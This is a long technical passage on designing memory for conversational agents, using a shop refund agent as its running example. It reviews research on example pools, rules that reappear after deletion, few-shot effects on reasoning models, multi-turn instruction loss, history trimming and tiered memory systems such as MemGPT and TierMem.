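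They also tried deleting records that the harness rarely retrieved. Together, the two deletion rules reduced the health agent's pool from 1,012 records to 248 and left its accuracy at 42.9 percent. The paper's formula deletes only records that meet both conditions, but the combined rule left smaller pools than either rule alone, so the experiment must have deleted records that met either one. A shop should be careful about deleting rarely retrieved records, because an example of an unusual and expensive request may go unused for months before someone needs it.

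A pool of only successful runs can still make an agent less predictable. Sarukkai and colleagues raised success in ALFWorld, the game about household chores, from 73 to 89 percent by storing successful runs. But when they repeated the same collection procedure five times on a database task, the resulting agents' performance varied noticeably. Small random differences in the first few records affected which later tasks succeeded, and therefore which records the harness stored next. Some successful runs also caused failures when an agent retrieved them for other tasks, because they included bad decisions that happened not to matter the first time. If a shop runs two copies of an agent and each adds to its own pool, the copies may gradually start to behave differently even though nobody has changed either one.

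### Stored rules that grow back

Some agents also condense their records into rules, such as "offer returning customers a gift card". Wang, Panaganti and Zhou argue that a wrong rule can come back after someone deletes it. While the rule is in the prompt, it affects what the agent does, and the harness stores the resulting transcripts. When the agent next looks for lessons in those transcripts, it may infer the same rule again. They call this *error reproduction*. If it occurs, a designer can't rely on deleting a rule to change the agent's behaviour, because the old transcripts still show the behaviour the rule produced.

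The proposed solution, Anti-Persistence, stores only transcripts and outcomes. For each new task, the harness either puts similar transcripts straight into the prompt or has a model turn them into advice: useful patterns of action, a plan, or warnings based on failures. It chooses between these options according to how well each has worked on similar tasks. After the task, it discards the advice.

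The experiments covered three models on three benchmarks, with ten rounds of learning and separate test tasks. The averages over the nine combinations were:

| What the agent keeps | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing (plain ReAct) | 40.6% |
| Transcripts | 53.5% |
| Rules | 49.0% |
| Transcripts and rules | 49.3% |
| Transcripts, with temporary advice (Anti-Persistence) | 59.9% |

Despite the paper's title, every type of memory beat no memory on average, and rules alone beat it in all nine combinations. But agents with rules mostly did worse than agents that kept only transcripts. The clearest evidence against keeping rules comes from four direct comparisons, in which agents that discarded their advice outperformed agents that stored it by 3.3 to 28 percentage points.

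Anti-Persistence came first in only seven of the nine combinations. With Gemma 4 on ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science, keeping both transcripts and rules scored slightly higher, at 56.3 percent against 54.1. The advantage also depends on tuning. The harness gives older results slightly less weight when it chooses between transcripts and advice. Multiplying their weight by 0.990 at each step instead of 0.998 reduced one model's success on WebShop, an online shopping test, from 54.0 to 44.7 percent, below the 50.7 percent it reached with plain transcripts.

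The evidence for error reproduction is weaker. In most of six settings, rules with a suspect "parent" were more likely to be suspect themselves. But a rule counted as suspect if tasks that used it failed more often, which could also happen if an agent retrieved it mainly for difficult tasks. In a separate test of 30 tasks, correct rules raised success from 23 to 40 percent, while deliberately wrong ones lowered it only to 20 percent, or about one task fewer. When GPT-5.5 screened new rules for an agent that kept only rules, the agent's success on WebShop rose from 38.7 to 46.0 percent. Adding the screened rules to Anti-Persistence lowered its success from 56.0 to 44.0 percent, so even rules that pass screening can reduce success.

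Almost none of this research on growing pools involves dialogue. Xiong and colleagues' agents handle one query at a time, and the benchmarks in *More Memory, Worse Agents* have no customer who replies. In a conversation, a customer might object to a mistake before the harness stored it as a success. But a customer who received a forbidden refund would probably be pleased, and a harness that measured success by satisfaction would store the conversation as a good example.

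### Copying more than the designer intended

Models can imitate an example's exact words as well as its approach. Orderique, Sun and Greenewald (2024), in *Domain Adaptable Prescriptive AI Agent for Enterprise*, describe a conversational agent from IBM and MIT that helps businesses analyse their data. An early version gave three very different queries the same reply, which was one of the example answers in its prompt. The team fixed this by switching models, writing longer instructions and removing the examples, so it isn't clear which change mattered most.

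When the new version's prompt included many of its own recent replies, it treated them as examples and fell back into the same rigid format. The team therefore limited the history to the last two exchanges. An agent's own earlier turns can act as examples even when none are retrieved.

Another part of the early version extracted price ranges from queries. When a user asked about the "BOS-ATL market" (flights between Boston and Atlanta), it reported a minimum price of BOS and a maximum of ATL. None of its examples included a pair of cities, so the model treated any two items joined by a hyphen as a price range. Telling the model to output only numbers helped somewhat, but adding examples about city pairs worked best. A refund agent also needs contrasting examples. If one example declines a gift-card refund, the designer should include another that accepts a gift card as payment for an exchange.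 Otherwise, the agent may learn to avoid gift cards altogether.

Copied facts are a greater danger than copied phrasing. RAISE's sample prompt included a construction year that the model could repeat for the wrong house. *Lightweight Tool Probing* (Mao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reduce this risk. Before any real task, a model tries the tools in an isolated environment, and the harness saves the tools' raw responses. At each step of a real task, the harness retrieves at most three short excerpts from these responses to show what the tools return, but identifiers such as order numbers still have to come from the live system. This raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score on BFCL, a test of tool use over several turns, from 41.75 to 49.75 percent, and used only 9 percent more tokens than plain tool calling.

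### How many examples, and in what order

More examples don't always help. In tests with the model Qwen3-Coder-Next, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou found that Anti-Persistence worked best when it retrieved five transcripts. With one transcript, it succeeded in 86.0 percent of ALFWorld tasks, with five in 96.0 percent, and with ten in 91.3 percent. Retrieving one example makes the agent depend on a single case, while the tenth-best match may be barely relevant to the task. The best number will vary between agents, so designers have to test it.

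The order of the examples matters almost as much as their selection. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, gave 15 models ten different sets of examples in ten different orders, on tasks such as sorting news articles and solving maths problems. On average, accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.25 percentage points when they changed the set and 1.97 points when they changed only the order. For GPT-5 nano, the order mattered slightly more than the set. Some earlier research found larger effects. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) cites a 2022 study in which reordering alone changed accuracy by about 15 percent in either direction.

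Li and colleagues could find a good order by testing 64 to 128 orders on about 250 development questions. But the best order for one set of maths problems was no better than a random order for another set. They didn't test dialogue, where the method would be harder to apply because each request retrieves different examples. Order can also add variation that a designer doesn't expect. If two customers word the same request differently, the harness may retrieve the same three examples in different orders. It can avoid this by using the ranking only to select examples, then always putting them in the prompt in a fixed order, such as by ID number.

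### Examples and reasoning models

Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, may benefit less from examples. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, gave five such models solved problems that closely matched each question, with full reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. Accuracy fell for every model, and fell further with more examples. On the 2025 AIME, a difficult maths exam, one example lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 percent, and three lowered it by up to 35 percent. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, three examples lowered it by 4 to 8 percent.

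In one case, the example and the new question were both about arranging the digits 1 to 8. The model copied the example's step of splitting the digits into two groups with sums of about 18, although the new question was about divisibility by 22 and needed a different method. Davis's mug example has a similar problem, in that the wording matches closely but the answer should be different.

Wang, Liang and colleagues then changed how the models used the examples. In their method, the model first compares the example with the new question and extracts whatever still applies. The harness then removes the example, and the model solves the question using only what it extracted. GPT-4.1 scored 48 percent on AIME with this method, compared with 34 percent with no example, and the small reasoning models also improved. For a refund agent, the comparison could include checking whether the rule in the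 example still applies. However, the method needs extra model calls for every request, and Wang, Liang and colleagues didn't test it in dialogue.

Other research suggests that one example can help. *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) found that three of the DeepSeek-R1 distilled models did best on the 2024 AIME with a single example, and that further examples rarely helped and often hurt. The largest of the three reportedly improved by 467 percent over answering directly. Since accuracy can't exceed 100 percent, its accuracy when answering directly must have been below 18 percent, and almost any reasonable prompt might have improved on that.

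*The Curse of CoT* (2025) reports that models learn less from examples when a long stretch of reasoning separates the examples from the answer, and do considerably better when the reasoning comes before the examples. An agent that writes long notes could therefore benefit from searching for examples again after writing the notes, as in Sarukkai and colleagues' design, so that the examples appear just before it acts.

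The results are more encouraging for interactive tasks. In *DETOUR* (2026), a search test in which a model can question a separate "memory agent", accuracy tended to be higher when the examples included more reasoning about when to use that agent, although the correlation wasn't always statistically significant. Mao and colleagues' examples of tool responses also helped. Both kinds of example contain information about an unfamiliar system that the model can't work out by reasoning, whereas a solved maths problem mostly demonstrates something the model can already do. That may explain the conflicting results, but no experiment has tested this directly. For now, a designer using a reasoning model should start without examples and add them for tool formats, house style and decisions the agent repeatedly gets wrong.

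### Curating a pool

To decide which examples to keep, a designer needs to know what happened when the agent used them. Sarukkai and colleagues score each record by the outcomes of the tasks that retrieved it:

$$Q(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i o_i\, f_i(\tau)}{\sum_i f_i(\tau)}$$

Here $o_i$ is 1 if task i succeeded and 0 if it failed, and $f_i(\tau)$ is the number of times the harness retrieved record τ during that task. Suppose the harness retrieved the mug example twice in each of two successful conversations and six times in a failed one. Its score is 0.4, because four of the ten retrievals came in successful conversations, although two of the three conversations succeeded. Keeping the highest-scoring record for each training task helped raise success in ALFWorld to 93 percent.

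The score helps find examples that may be harmful, but it doesn't prove that they are. Conversations that go wrong often last longer, which gives them more weight, and some examples match mainly difficult requests. Scores based on only a few uses are also unreliable. If conversations that use an example succeed 80 percent of the time, there is about a one-in-four chance that three or fewer of the first five will succeed. A rule that deletes anything below 70 percent after five uses would then remove a good example.

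A shop could manage its pool as follows:

1. Write a small set of examples by hand, covering the common requests and the decisions that the agent gets wrong. Pair each refusal with a similar request that the agent should accept. Replace names, prices and order numbers with placeholders, so that the agent has to get the facts from its tools.

2. Label every example with the rules it depends on. When a rule changes, have the harness exclude the affected examples until someone has rewritten them.

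3. Add a past conversation only after checking the final state of the order and reading the transcript for violations that the database can't show, such as a refund issued before the customer said yes. Store the conversation itself, and put general rules in the system prompt, where the designer controls them.

4. Test the agent with no examples, then with one, three and five, running each task several times. Compare pass^k as well as the average, and set a minimum similarity so that the harness retrieves nothing when there is no good match. Keep the test tasks out of the pool.

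5. Record which examples were in the prompt for every reply. When an example has a low score, take frozen transcripts of conversations that used it and sample the next reply with and without it. Delete the example if the replies are better without it.

6. After deleting a bad example, use the same log to find stored conversations in which the agent had seen it. Check those too, since they may contain the same mistake.

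7. Save a numbered version of the pool, and let the live agent use only versions that have passed the tests. New conversations can wait in a separate queue. This prevents copies of the agent from diverging, and if behaviour changes after an update, the designer can go back to the previous version and compare the two.

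## Handling the history of one conversation

Even without an example pool or an external store, an agent can use the conversation history. When a conversation is short, the whole history fits in the model's context window, so the model can read everything the customer has said. But agents still make mistakes in such conversations far more often than when the customer says everything in one message.

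### The same instruction, in pieces

Laban and Hayashi showed this by splitting up instructions that models normally handle well. In one maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he needs to reach 60. The right answer is five hours. In the split version, a simulated user starts by asking how long it will be before Jay is ready for his snowball fight, then adds one fact per message. A model given only the rate of 20 an hour and the target of 60 may well answer three hours, and that answer is still in the prompt when the user mentions the melting.

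The experiment covered 600 instructions from six tasks: writing Python functions, database queries and API calls, solving maths problems, captioning tables and summarising documents. Fifteen models worked through each instruction ten times in each form, which came to more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Except in the summary task, the conversations typically fitted within 8,000 tokens, so the models had plenty of room for the history.

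Splitting the instructions lowered every model's score on every task, by 39 percent on average. Aptitude, the score in a model's better runs, fell 16 percent, while unreliability, the gap between its better and worse runs, rose 112 percent, to about 50 points. Stronger models did not hold up better. GPT-4.1 lost 38 percent, about the same as the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The exact rise in unreliability means little, because four of the six tasks are pass/fail and the gap is a crude measure for those. The small fall in aptitude is more informative, because it shows that a model that failed an instruction in one conversation could usually solve it in another with the same pieces.

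Rewording can't explain the loss. When Laban and Hayashi gave the models all the reworded pieces at once, as a bullet list in a single message, scores were 95 percent of normal, so the pieces still contain the necessary information in usable wording. The researchers had excluded any instruction whose score fell by more than a fifth when reworded, which partly guaranteed a small loss here but also made the remaining instructions a cleaner test. In the conversation, the pieces instead arrive over several turns, with the model's own replies in between.

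Splitting an instruction across just two messages can make a model much less reliable. In a smaller test, the researchers split 31 complex instructions into two to eight pieces. GPT-4o's unreliability rose from 19 points with the whole instruction to 49 with two pieces and 71 with eight. They conclude that the number of pieces matters little. GPT-4o-mini's results (45 points with two pieces, 56 with eight) fit that conclusion better than GPT-4o's do.

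Some tasks don't have this problem. When the same two models translated a document that arrived two sentences at a time, their scores didn't fall, because a new sentence doesn't require changes to the earlier translations. Similarly, there is little risk for a customer who asks where her order is and then asks about delivery charges. The risk is greater for Mei Davis, who has a return and two exchanges to arrange, because each of her messages can change the right response to the ones before it.

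### Four suggested causes

Laban and Hayashi suggest four causes based on the logs, one of which is that models answer too soon. In the code and maths tasks, conversations scored 30.9 on average when the model first attempted a full answer in the first fifth of the turns, compared with 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. Part of that gap may arise because a conversation ends as soon as an answer is right. If the researchers measured timing against the conversation's actual length, a correct first answer always counted as a late one.

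Models also build on their wrong answers instead of starting again. Each new attempt tended to be longer than the last, and the final attempts were 20 to 300 percent longer than answers to the full instruction. Even the correct programs were 27 percent longer, which suggests they still contained code for guesses the user had since overruled.

Facts from the middle of a conversation have less influence than those at either end. In the summary task, the user supplied new documents at each turn. After eight turns, 20 percent of the citations were to documents from the last turn and 13 percent to documents from the first, but only 8 percent each to documents from the second and third.

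The last suspected cause is long replies, which give a model more room to make assumptions that it later treats as the user's requirements. On five of the six tasks (all but API calls), conversations with the shortest replies scored 10 to 50 percent higher than those with the longest. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, wrote replies about a third longer than the other models did, and their scores fell just as much.

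All of this evidence is correlational. The analysis of reply lengths is the most careful because it compares runs of the same instruction, but a conversation that has already gone wrong may also cause longer replies. Finding out what makes conversations go wrong requires experiments that change the history and measure the effect.

### Recaps, repetition and other repairs

If scattered facts are the problem, repeating them should help. Laban and Hayashi tried this in two ways on the four pass/fail tasks. With a *recap*, the conversation runs to its end, and then a last message tells the model that its answers were wrong, lists every piece again and asks for another attempt. With *repetition*, every user message restates all the earlier pieces before adding a new one. The share of the loss that a repair recovers is

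$$\frac{\text{repaired} - \text{split}}{\text{full} - \text{split}}$$

For GPT-4o's recap, this is (76.6 − 59.1)/(93.0 − 59.1), or 52 percent.

| | Full instruction | All pieces at once | Split | Split, with recap | Split, with repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 65.3 |
| Share of loss recovered | | | | 52% | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |
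| Share of loss recovered | | | | 44% | 31% |

The paper reports that repetition recovers 15 to 20 percent of the loss, which matches the result for GPT-4o but understates the gain for GPT-4o-mini. The recap recovers more, but no live agent could use it in this form, because the harness has no information about which message will be the last or whether the answers so far are wrong.

The recap's last message contains the same list of pieces that GPT-4o received in a fresh conversation, where it scored 90.9. With the failed conversation still in the prompt, GPT-4o scored only 76.6, even though it also got credit for any right answer it had given earlier. The history therefore lowered GPT-4o's score by at least 14 points, and GPT-4o-mini's by at least 18.

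Warning the model that the user might not give all the information at once barely helps. When the researchers added this warning to GPT-4o's system prompt and told it that it could ask for clarification, its average score rose from 59.1 to 60.2. Its score rose by almost 7 points on code but fell by 6 on API calls.

Reducing randomness by setting the temperature to zero doesn't solve the problem either. With both the model and the simulated user at zero, GPT-4o's unreliability in split conversations was still 29.7 points, and GPT-4o-mini's was 30.5. Models aren't perfectly deterministic even at this setting, and one different word in an early reply can change every turn after it.

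### Mismatched intent as a rival explanation

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, blame the exchange between user and model. Companies train models to be helpful, so a model that lacks information guesses what a typical user would want and answers that. The simulated user then adds another fact without objecting to the guess, and the model takes this as approval. Formally, they write the probability of a response R, given the conversation C, as a sum over the user's possible intentions I:

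$$P(R \mid C) = \sum_{I} P(R \mid I)\, P(I \mid C)$$

Here $P(R \mid I)$ reflects how well the model carries out a clear request, which according to the paper should stay about the same in a conversation. $P(I \mid C)$ reflects how well the model works out what the request is, and the paper argues that this ability collapses.

Their repair puts another model, the *mediator*, between the user and the assistant. The mediator reads the conversation and rewrites it as one complete request in the user's voice, and the assistant answers that. For guidance, the mediator has a short set of rules, which a model wrote after comparing failed conversations with successful single-message versions of the same tasks. They ran the four pass/fail tasks five times each:

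| Model | Full instruction | Split | Split, with mediator | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 | 61% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 | 62% |

(The paper prints 92.7 as GPT-5.2's average for the full instruction, but its four task scores average 91.1.)

The mediator also made the models more predictable, shrinking the gap between the best and worst of the five runs by 14 to 17 points. Memory tools helped much less. GPT-4o-mini scored 56.5 with Mem0, a system that stores facts about the user and retrieves them, and 54.7 with a summary of the conversation. Its prompt already contained the facts, so these tools added little.

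These results show that the mediator works, but they don't establish why. Liu and colleagues argue that users' messages leave out information, which a system can restore only if it knows the user's habits. But by the end of these test conversations, the user has supplied all the information. In the earlier experiment, GPT-4o-mini scored 84.4 when given a plain list of the user's messages, well above its 73.9 with the mediator, and making such a list requires no guesses about the user's intentions. The comparison is rough because the two experiments reveal the pieces in different orders. The mediator may help simply because one of its rules is to gather the facts that the user gave and ignore the AI's replies.

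Their criticism of the simulated user is stronger, since that user seldom objects to a wrong guess. Davis would probably object if the agent offered to return the wrong item, and that might correct the agent's mistake. Laban and Hayashi expect real conversations to go worse than simulated ones, because real people also misunderstand things and give up in frustration. Settling the question would require running the same tasks with real people.

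### Taking the agent's own replies out

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested whether the earlier replies cause the harm. They replayed 2,973 split conversations with five models, keeping the user's messages and replacing every earlier reply with "Acknowledged". The average score rose by only 2.7 points out of 100. On a controlled subset of 264 conversations, the score rose by 6.9 points with the single word and by 6.8 when they repeated the word until each reply was as long as the original. The gain therefore came from removing the content of the old replies rather than from shortening them.

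They also took 237 conversations that had gone wrong, replaced one reply at a time and let the model continue from there. In 64 percent of these conversations, at least one replacement improved the result. On the pass/fail tasks, a single replacement could turn failure into success in 48 percent of conversations. These percentages overstate the method's effect, because each conversation got about six attempts, and rerunning a failed conversation sometimes works by luck. Still, in a check with Qwen3-14B, replacing a reply worked better than rerunning the conversation. Most individual replacements changed nothing, so the damage tends to come from a few bad replies.

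Together with the recap, these results suggest that a harness has to both remove the model's replies and gather the user's scattered facts. Removing only the replies gains about 3 points. Gathering the facts but keeping the replies raised GPT-4o's score by 17.5 points, and the single list of pieces, which does both, raised it by 31.8. The experiments used different models, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but neither change alone came close to the gain from both.

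The same thing happens when the evidence is a video instead of text. In *The Cost of Conversation* (2026), 18 models had access to every frame throughout while a user gave them clues to a question. The models kept 97.0 percent of their normal performance when the clues came together and 75.2 percent when the clues came one at a time. Wrong early answers biased the later ones. The models also became less sensitive to the relevant frames as the history grew, until the experimenters removed the old replies.

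All these tests use artificial conversations in which every message adds to a single task, while real chats are looser. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had four models, including GPT-5.2, continue real conversations from public logs, using either the full history or shortened versions. GPT-5 judged which replies were better. When a one-sentence summary replaced each earlier AI reply, the new replies were often better than with the full history, and about 25 percent shorter. Keeping only the last exchange often worked as well as keeping everything. Both shortened histories used roughly an eighth of the text. Removing all the AI's replies lowered quality modestly, and removing the whole history lowered it a lot.

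So little history was enough partly because 36 percent of the users' messages made sense on their own. Old replies could also cause errors. In one chat, a user received code for plotting data with a method called UMAP, then asked for code that used another method, t-SNE. The model carried over a setting from the old code, which introduced a bug. Without the old reply in the prompt, it wrote correct code. But another user, who had asked for references, wrote "The second one is not working", which no model can answer properly without seeing the list.

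### When the customer keeps suggesting something else

Customers also push back against correct refusals. If the refund agent won't refund to a gift card, the customer may ask for store credit, then for a bank transfer. In *Stop Listening to Me!*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models in a similar situation, using three sets of multiple-choice medical questions. The model first chose between the right answer and a wrong one. Each later message proposed another wrong answer and let the model keep its current answer or switch. A conversation counted as a success only if the model never picked a wrong answer.

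On average, the models scored 14 to 17 points lower than when they saw all the options at once. This average probably exaggerates the effect. The 8B, 14B and 32B versions of Qwen 3 all ended at about 6 percent on one set of questions and 13 percent on the other two, which are almost exactly the chances of calling four coin flips correctly (1 in 16) and three coin flips correctly (1 in 8). Three models of such different sizes are unlikely to be equally bad at medicine, so the test's prompts or its way of reading their answers may have been at fault. Without these three models, the average loss is 7 to 10 points. GPT-5.2 lost less than 3 points on every set.

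Sticking to a refusal was harder. When the researchers removed the right answer, the model should have kept choosing "none of the above". GPT-5.2 did so to the end in 70 percent of conversations on one set and 49 percent on the other two. The paper reports average losses of 32 to 37 points for this test, but the true size of the loss is unclear because the paper calculates it from the models' accuracy on the original questions. It should have used how often they chose "none of the above" with all the options in view.

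The study's most useful comparison is between how often models change their answers when they should and when they shouldn't. After a correct refusal on case reports from medical journals, GPT-4o accepted the right answer 94 percent of the time when the next message proposed it, but it also accepted a wrong one 53 percent of the time. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 93 and 20 percent. A shop's agent should likewise change its answer when a customer points out that her order has arrived, but not when she merely asks again. Testers should measure both rates, because an agent that never changes its answer would score perfectly on a test of firmness alone.

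### Drift that levels off

Designers often fear that an agent follows its instructions less and less as a conversation goes on. *Drift No More?* (2025) studied drift in rewriting tasks and on τ-bench, and found that it levelled off instead of growing without limit. Reminders shifted the level at which it settled. The simplest process with this behaviour adds a fixed amount of drift $a$ at each turn and removes a share $b$ of what has built up:

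$$D_{t+1} = (1-b)\,D_t + a$$

Drift then settles at $a/b$. With $a = 2$ and $b = 0.25$, it settles at 8. A reminder that raised $b$ to 0.5 would lower that to 4.

The quality of answers to real patients' questions follows a similar curve. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question of a thread to 64.3 on the second and 59.0 on the third, then stayed at about 60. GPT-4o fell from 58.2 to 50.2 over the same questions and also levelled off. However, the scores may have fallen because follow-up questions are harder, and only 40 of the 238 threads were long enough to count towards the last point on the curve.

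Neither result shows, turn by turn, whether an agent still obeys its system prompt. A designer can measure this with fixed transcripts of different lengths that all end with the same forbidden request, such as a refund to a gift card. The tester then plots the refusal rate against the number of turns. If the rate stops falling after a few turns, reminders can raise it overall, and long conversations need no special treatment. If it keeps falling, the harness should restart from a short record of the conversation after a set number of turns.

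### Newer models

The split-instruction effect has shrunk a little on the original tasks but is still large. When Laban and his team repeated the six tasks with models from GPT-5 onward, the average loss was 33 percent, down from 39 percent, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* (February 2026). On Python tasks, some models lost only 10 to 20 percent. In the mediator experiment, however, GPT-5.2 lost 47 percent, more than the 38 percent lost by GPT-4o-mini, a much older and smaller model.

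Models released in 2026 still have the problem. Li and colleagues ran the original tasks on models including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. In 977 of 2,989 comparisons, the model failed on the split version where it had succeeded with the full instruction, or scored at least 10 points lower. The loss varied with the task and the model, and a high score on full instructions didn't predict a small loss.

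Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, found smaller losses with ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemma 4. They split up questions that require several facts and let the models consult retrieved documents. Scores fell 11.7 percent on average, and unreliability rose 47 percent. But giving short factual answers is a different task from writing code, so the smaller losses can't be attributed to newer models. No one appears to have published results on the original six tasks for the strongest models of late 2026.

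### What to keep, restate and drop

The harness should keep the customer's messages word for word, because they are usually short and are the best evidence of what she wants. The harness should also keep the latest exchange in full, because a reply such as "yes" or "the second one" can't be understood without it.

The system can shorten each of the agent's older replies to a sentence. It can delete guesses, drafts and options that the customer turned down, since the model tends to build on them. It has to retain promises and offers. If the agent told Davis that it would waive a fee, she will remember, and the next reply has to take that into account.

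Before the agent decides anything important, the harness can gather the customer's requests into one list and put it at the end of the prompt, in place of the full transcript:

```
What the customer has asked for:
  Return the water bottle.
  Exchange the pet bed for the cheapest one.
  Exchange the office chair for the cheapest one.
  If only one is possible, do the one that saves her the most.
Changes made to the order so far: none.
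Promises made so far: none.
Last reply, in full: (the three options, numbered, with the saving for each)
New message: "The second one, then."
```

Ordinary code can copy the customer's messages into such a list. Copying avoids rewriting errors, but if she changes her mind, the list will contain both versions. A model can work out which version is current and rewrite the list, but the harness should then keep her original words beside it so that mistakes are easy to spot. The list shouldn't be the only change, since repeating the customer's past messages didn't help by itself in the IRMA tests.

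The agent also has to avoid acting too soon. A premature answer in the split-instruction tests only put a bad guess into the history, but a premature action in a shop can rule out what the customer asks for next, as Davis's return ruled out her exchanges. Since a hint in the system prompt raised GPT-4o's score by only about a point, a check in code is safer. The harness can block the return tool until the agent has asked whether the customer wants to change anything else on the order.

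When a customer says the agent has misunderstood, the harness can build the next prompt from the list and leave out the failed attempt. Laban and Hayashi advise users to do this manually by asking the model to consolidate everything they have told it and taking the result to a new chat. A harness can do it without the customer noticing. The new prompt must include any changes the agent has already made to the order, or it may make them again.

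If the agent searches for documents, it should usually search with all of the user's messages. Compared with using the full question, Handa and Azad found an average loss of 5.1 points when the system searched with everything the user had said and 7.1 points when it used only the latest message. BM25, which matches exact words, however, did better with the latest message alone. For some retrieval systems, repeating the information from earlier turns nearly eliminated the loss.

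Any cut to the history may remove something the agent needs. Before adopting one, a designer can use frozen transcripts to compare the agent's replies with the full and shortened histories, on average quality and variation. The transcripts should include messages that refer to something the agent said several turns earlier. Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to predict, for each message, whether the model should see its past replies. A team without enough logs to train one can store the full replies outside the prompt and give the model a tool for looking them up.

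## Storing and updating facts across conversations

When a conversation ends, its history leaves the prompt, so the harness has to save anything the agent will need next time. Suppose Mei Davis's water bottle arrives scratched. She and the refund agent agree on a $12 refund, but she asks it to hold the money until she has checked the bottle for leaks. A week later she reports that the lid also sticks, and they settle on $18 instead. In a third conversation she writes, "It doesn't leak. Please send what we agreed." To send her $18, the system has to save the amount, replace it when it changes and put it back in the prompt, and the model has to act on it, and each of these four steps can fail even if the others work.

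### Moving text in and out of the prompt

In 2023, GPT-4 could process about 8,000 tokens at a time, or roughly 140 short messages. To work around this limit, Packer, Wooders and colleagues (2023) borrowed a technique from operating systems, which make a computer's memory seem larger by moving data between fast memory and disk. Their system, MemGPT, later became Letta.

MemGPT's tiered memory has a *main context*, which is the prompt, and an *external context*, which is everything outside it. The main context starts with fixed instructions. Next comes the working context, a block of limited size for key facts, and then a queue of recent messages. The external context consists of recall storage, which keeps every message, and archival storage, which holds any other text the model chooses to save. The model moves text between them with function calls, which work like calls to any other tool.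 Davis's refund would go through these steps:

1. She accepts $12. The harness adds her message to the queue and copies it to recall storage.
2. The model calls a function that writes "Agreed refund for scratched bottle: $12, on hold" into the working context.
3. If the prompt reaches about 70 percent of the context window, the harness inserts a warning, so that the model can save anything else that matters. When the window is full, the harness removes perhaps half of the queue, and a model combines the removed messages with the previous summary into a new one.
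4. She accepts $18. The model has to call the function that replaces the old line. If it adds a new line instead, both amounts stay in the prompt.
5. In the third conversation, the working context is already in the prompt, so the model can read the amount there. If the model never wrote it there, it has to search the external context. The harness then adds the results to the queue and calls the model again.
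6. The model requests a refund of $18.

Apart from the automatic copying and summarising, the model decides which facts to save, correct and look up. A designer can edit the stored text but can't be sure that the model will save, correct or look up facts when it should.

In a test with questions about five earlier conversations, MemGPT raised GPT-4's accuracy from 32.1 percent to 92.5 percent. However, GPT-4 alone saw only a summary of those conversations, while MemGPT could search every message. The test did not try giving GPT-4 the full conversations, which would have fit in its prompt at about 60 messages, or 3,000 tokens, in total. The results therefore show how much a summary can lose, but not that the model needs to manage its own memory.

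### Summaries backed by the full record

Summarizing a conversation means choosing what to keep before the user asks the next question. *From Lossy to Verified* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a summary that reduces a severe peanut allergy to "dietary preferences", which is useless when the user asks whether a snack is safe.

TierMem keeps the full record in pages of about 1,000 tokens and links every summary to the pages it came from. A small trained model called a router reads the summaries that match a question and decides whether they are enough to answer it. If they aren't, the system reads the linked pages. It can then save what it found as a new summary, so that it can answer similar questions later with less reading.

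On LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations spread over many sessions, summaries alone gave 75.5 percent accuracy and the full record gave 87.3. TierMem reached 85.1 and went back to the record for 39 percent of the questions. Zhu and colleagues report that it used 54 percent less input than always reading the record. That figure excludes the text the router reads; including it reduces the saving to 46 percent.

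TierMem was less useful for facts that had changed. On the 78 questions of this kind in LongMemEval, another recall test, the system answered 75.6 percent using summaries alone, 74.4 percent using TierMem and 84.6 percent using the full record. Perhaps the router treats an outdated summary as complete. For example, "Agreed refund: $12" precisely answers the question about Davis's refund, so nothing suggests that the system should check.

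A better model can't make up for a poor search. In *MEMTIER*, Sidik and Rokach (2026) built a tiered memory that runs on a laptop with a small model. It raised accuracy on LongMemEval from 5.0 to 38.2 percent. Using a far larger model to write the answers didn't improve accuracy, which suggests that the search often missed the right text.

### Scores on recall tests

Zhu and colleagues also ran six other memory systems on both tests: GAM, MemR3, LightMem, O-mem, MemOS and Mem0. All of them used GPT-4.1-mini, so the scores are better for comparing designs than for judging how much the best agents of late 2026 can recall.

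| System | Reads the original messages? | LoCoMo | LongMemEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| TierMem, always using the record | Yes | 87.3% | 80.8% |
| GAM | Yes | 86.9% | 76.4% |
| MemR3 | Yes | 86.0% | 74.2% |
| TierMem with router | When needed | 85.1% | 75.2% |
| LightMem | No | 77.3% | 71.6% |
| O-mem | No | 76.4% | 62.0% |
| MemOS | No | 75.3% | 65.2% |
| Mem0 | No | 68.4% | 59.6% |

Systems that can go back to the original messages did best on both tests, but they used more input tokens. GAM used nearly 16,000 per LoCoMo question, while Mem0 used about 1,100.

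*AgentMemBench* (Cherif, 2026) compared five simpler strategies using a 7-billion-parameter model. On LoCoMo, similarity search put the right passage among its top five results 57.3 percent of the time. The other four strategies were recent turns, summaries, a graph of people and things, and recent turns plus web search, and none scored above 0.5 percent. Recent turns can't contain something from many sessions ago. The result for summaries is harder to believe, since summary-based systems answered most LoCoMo questions correctly in the other comparison. It may come from the way Cherif built or scored the summaries.

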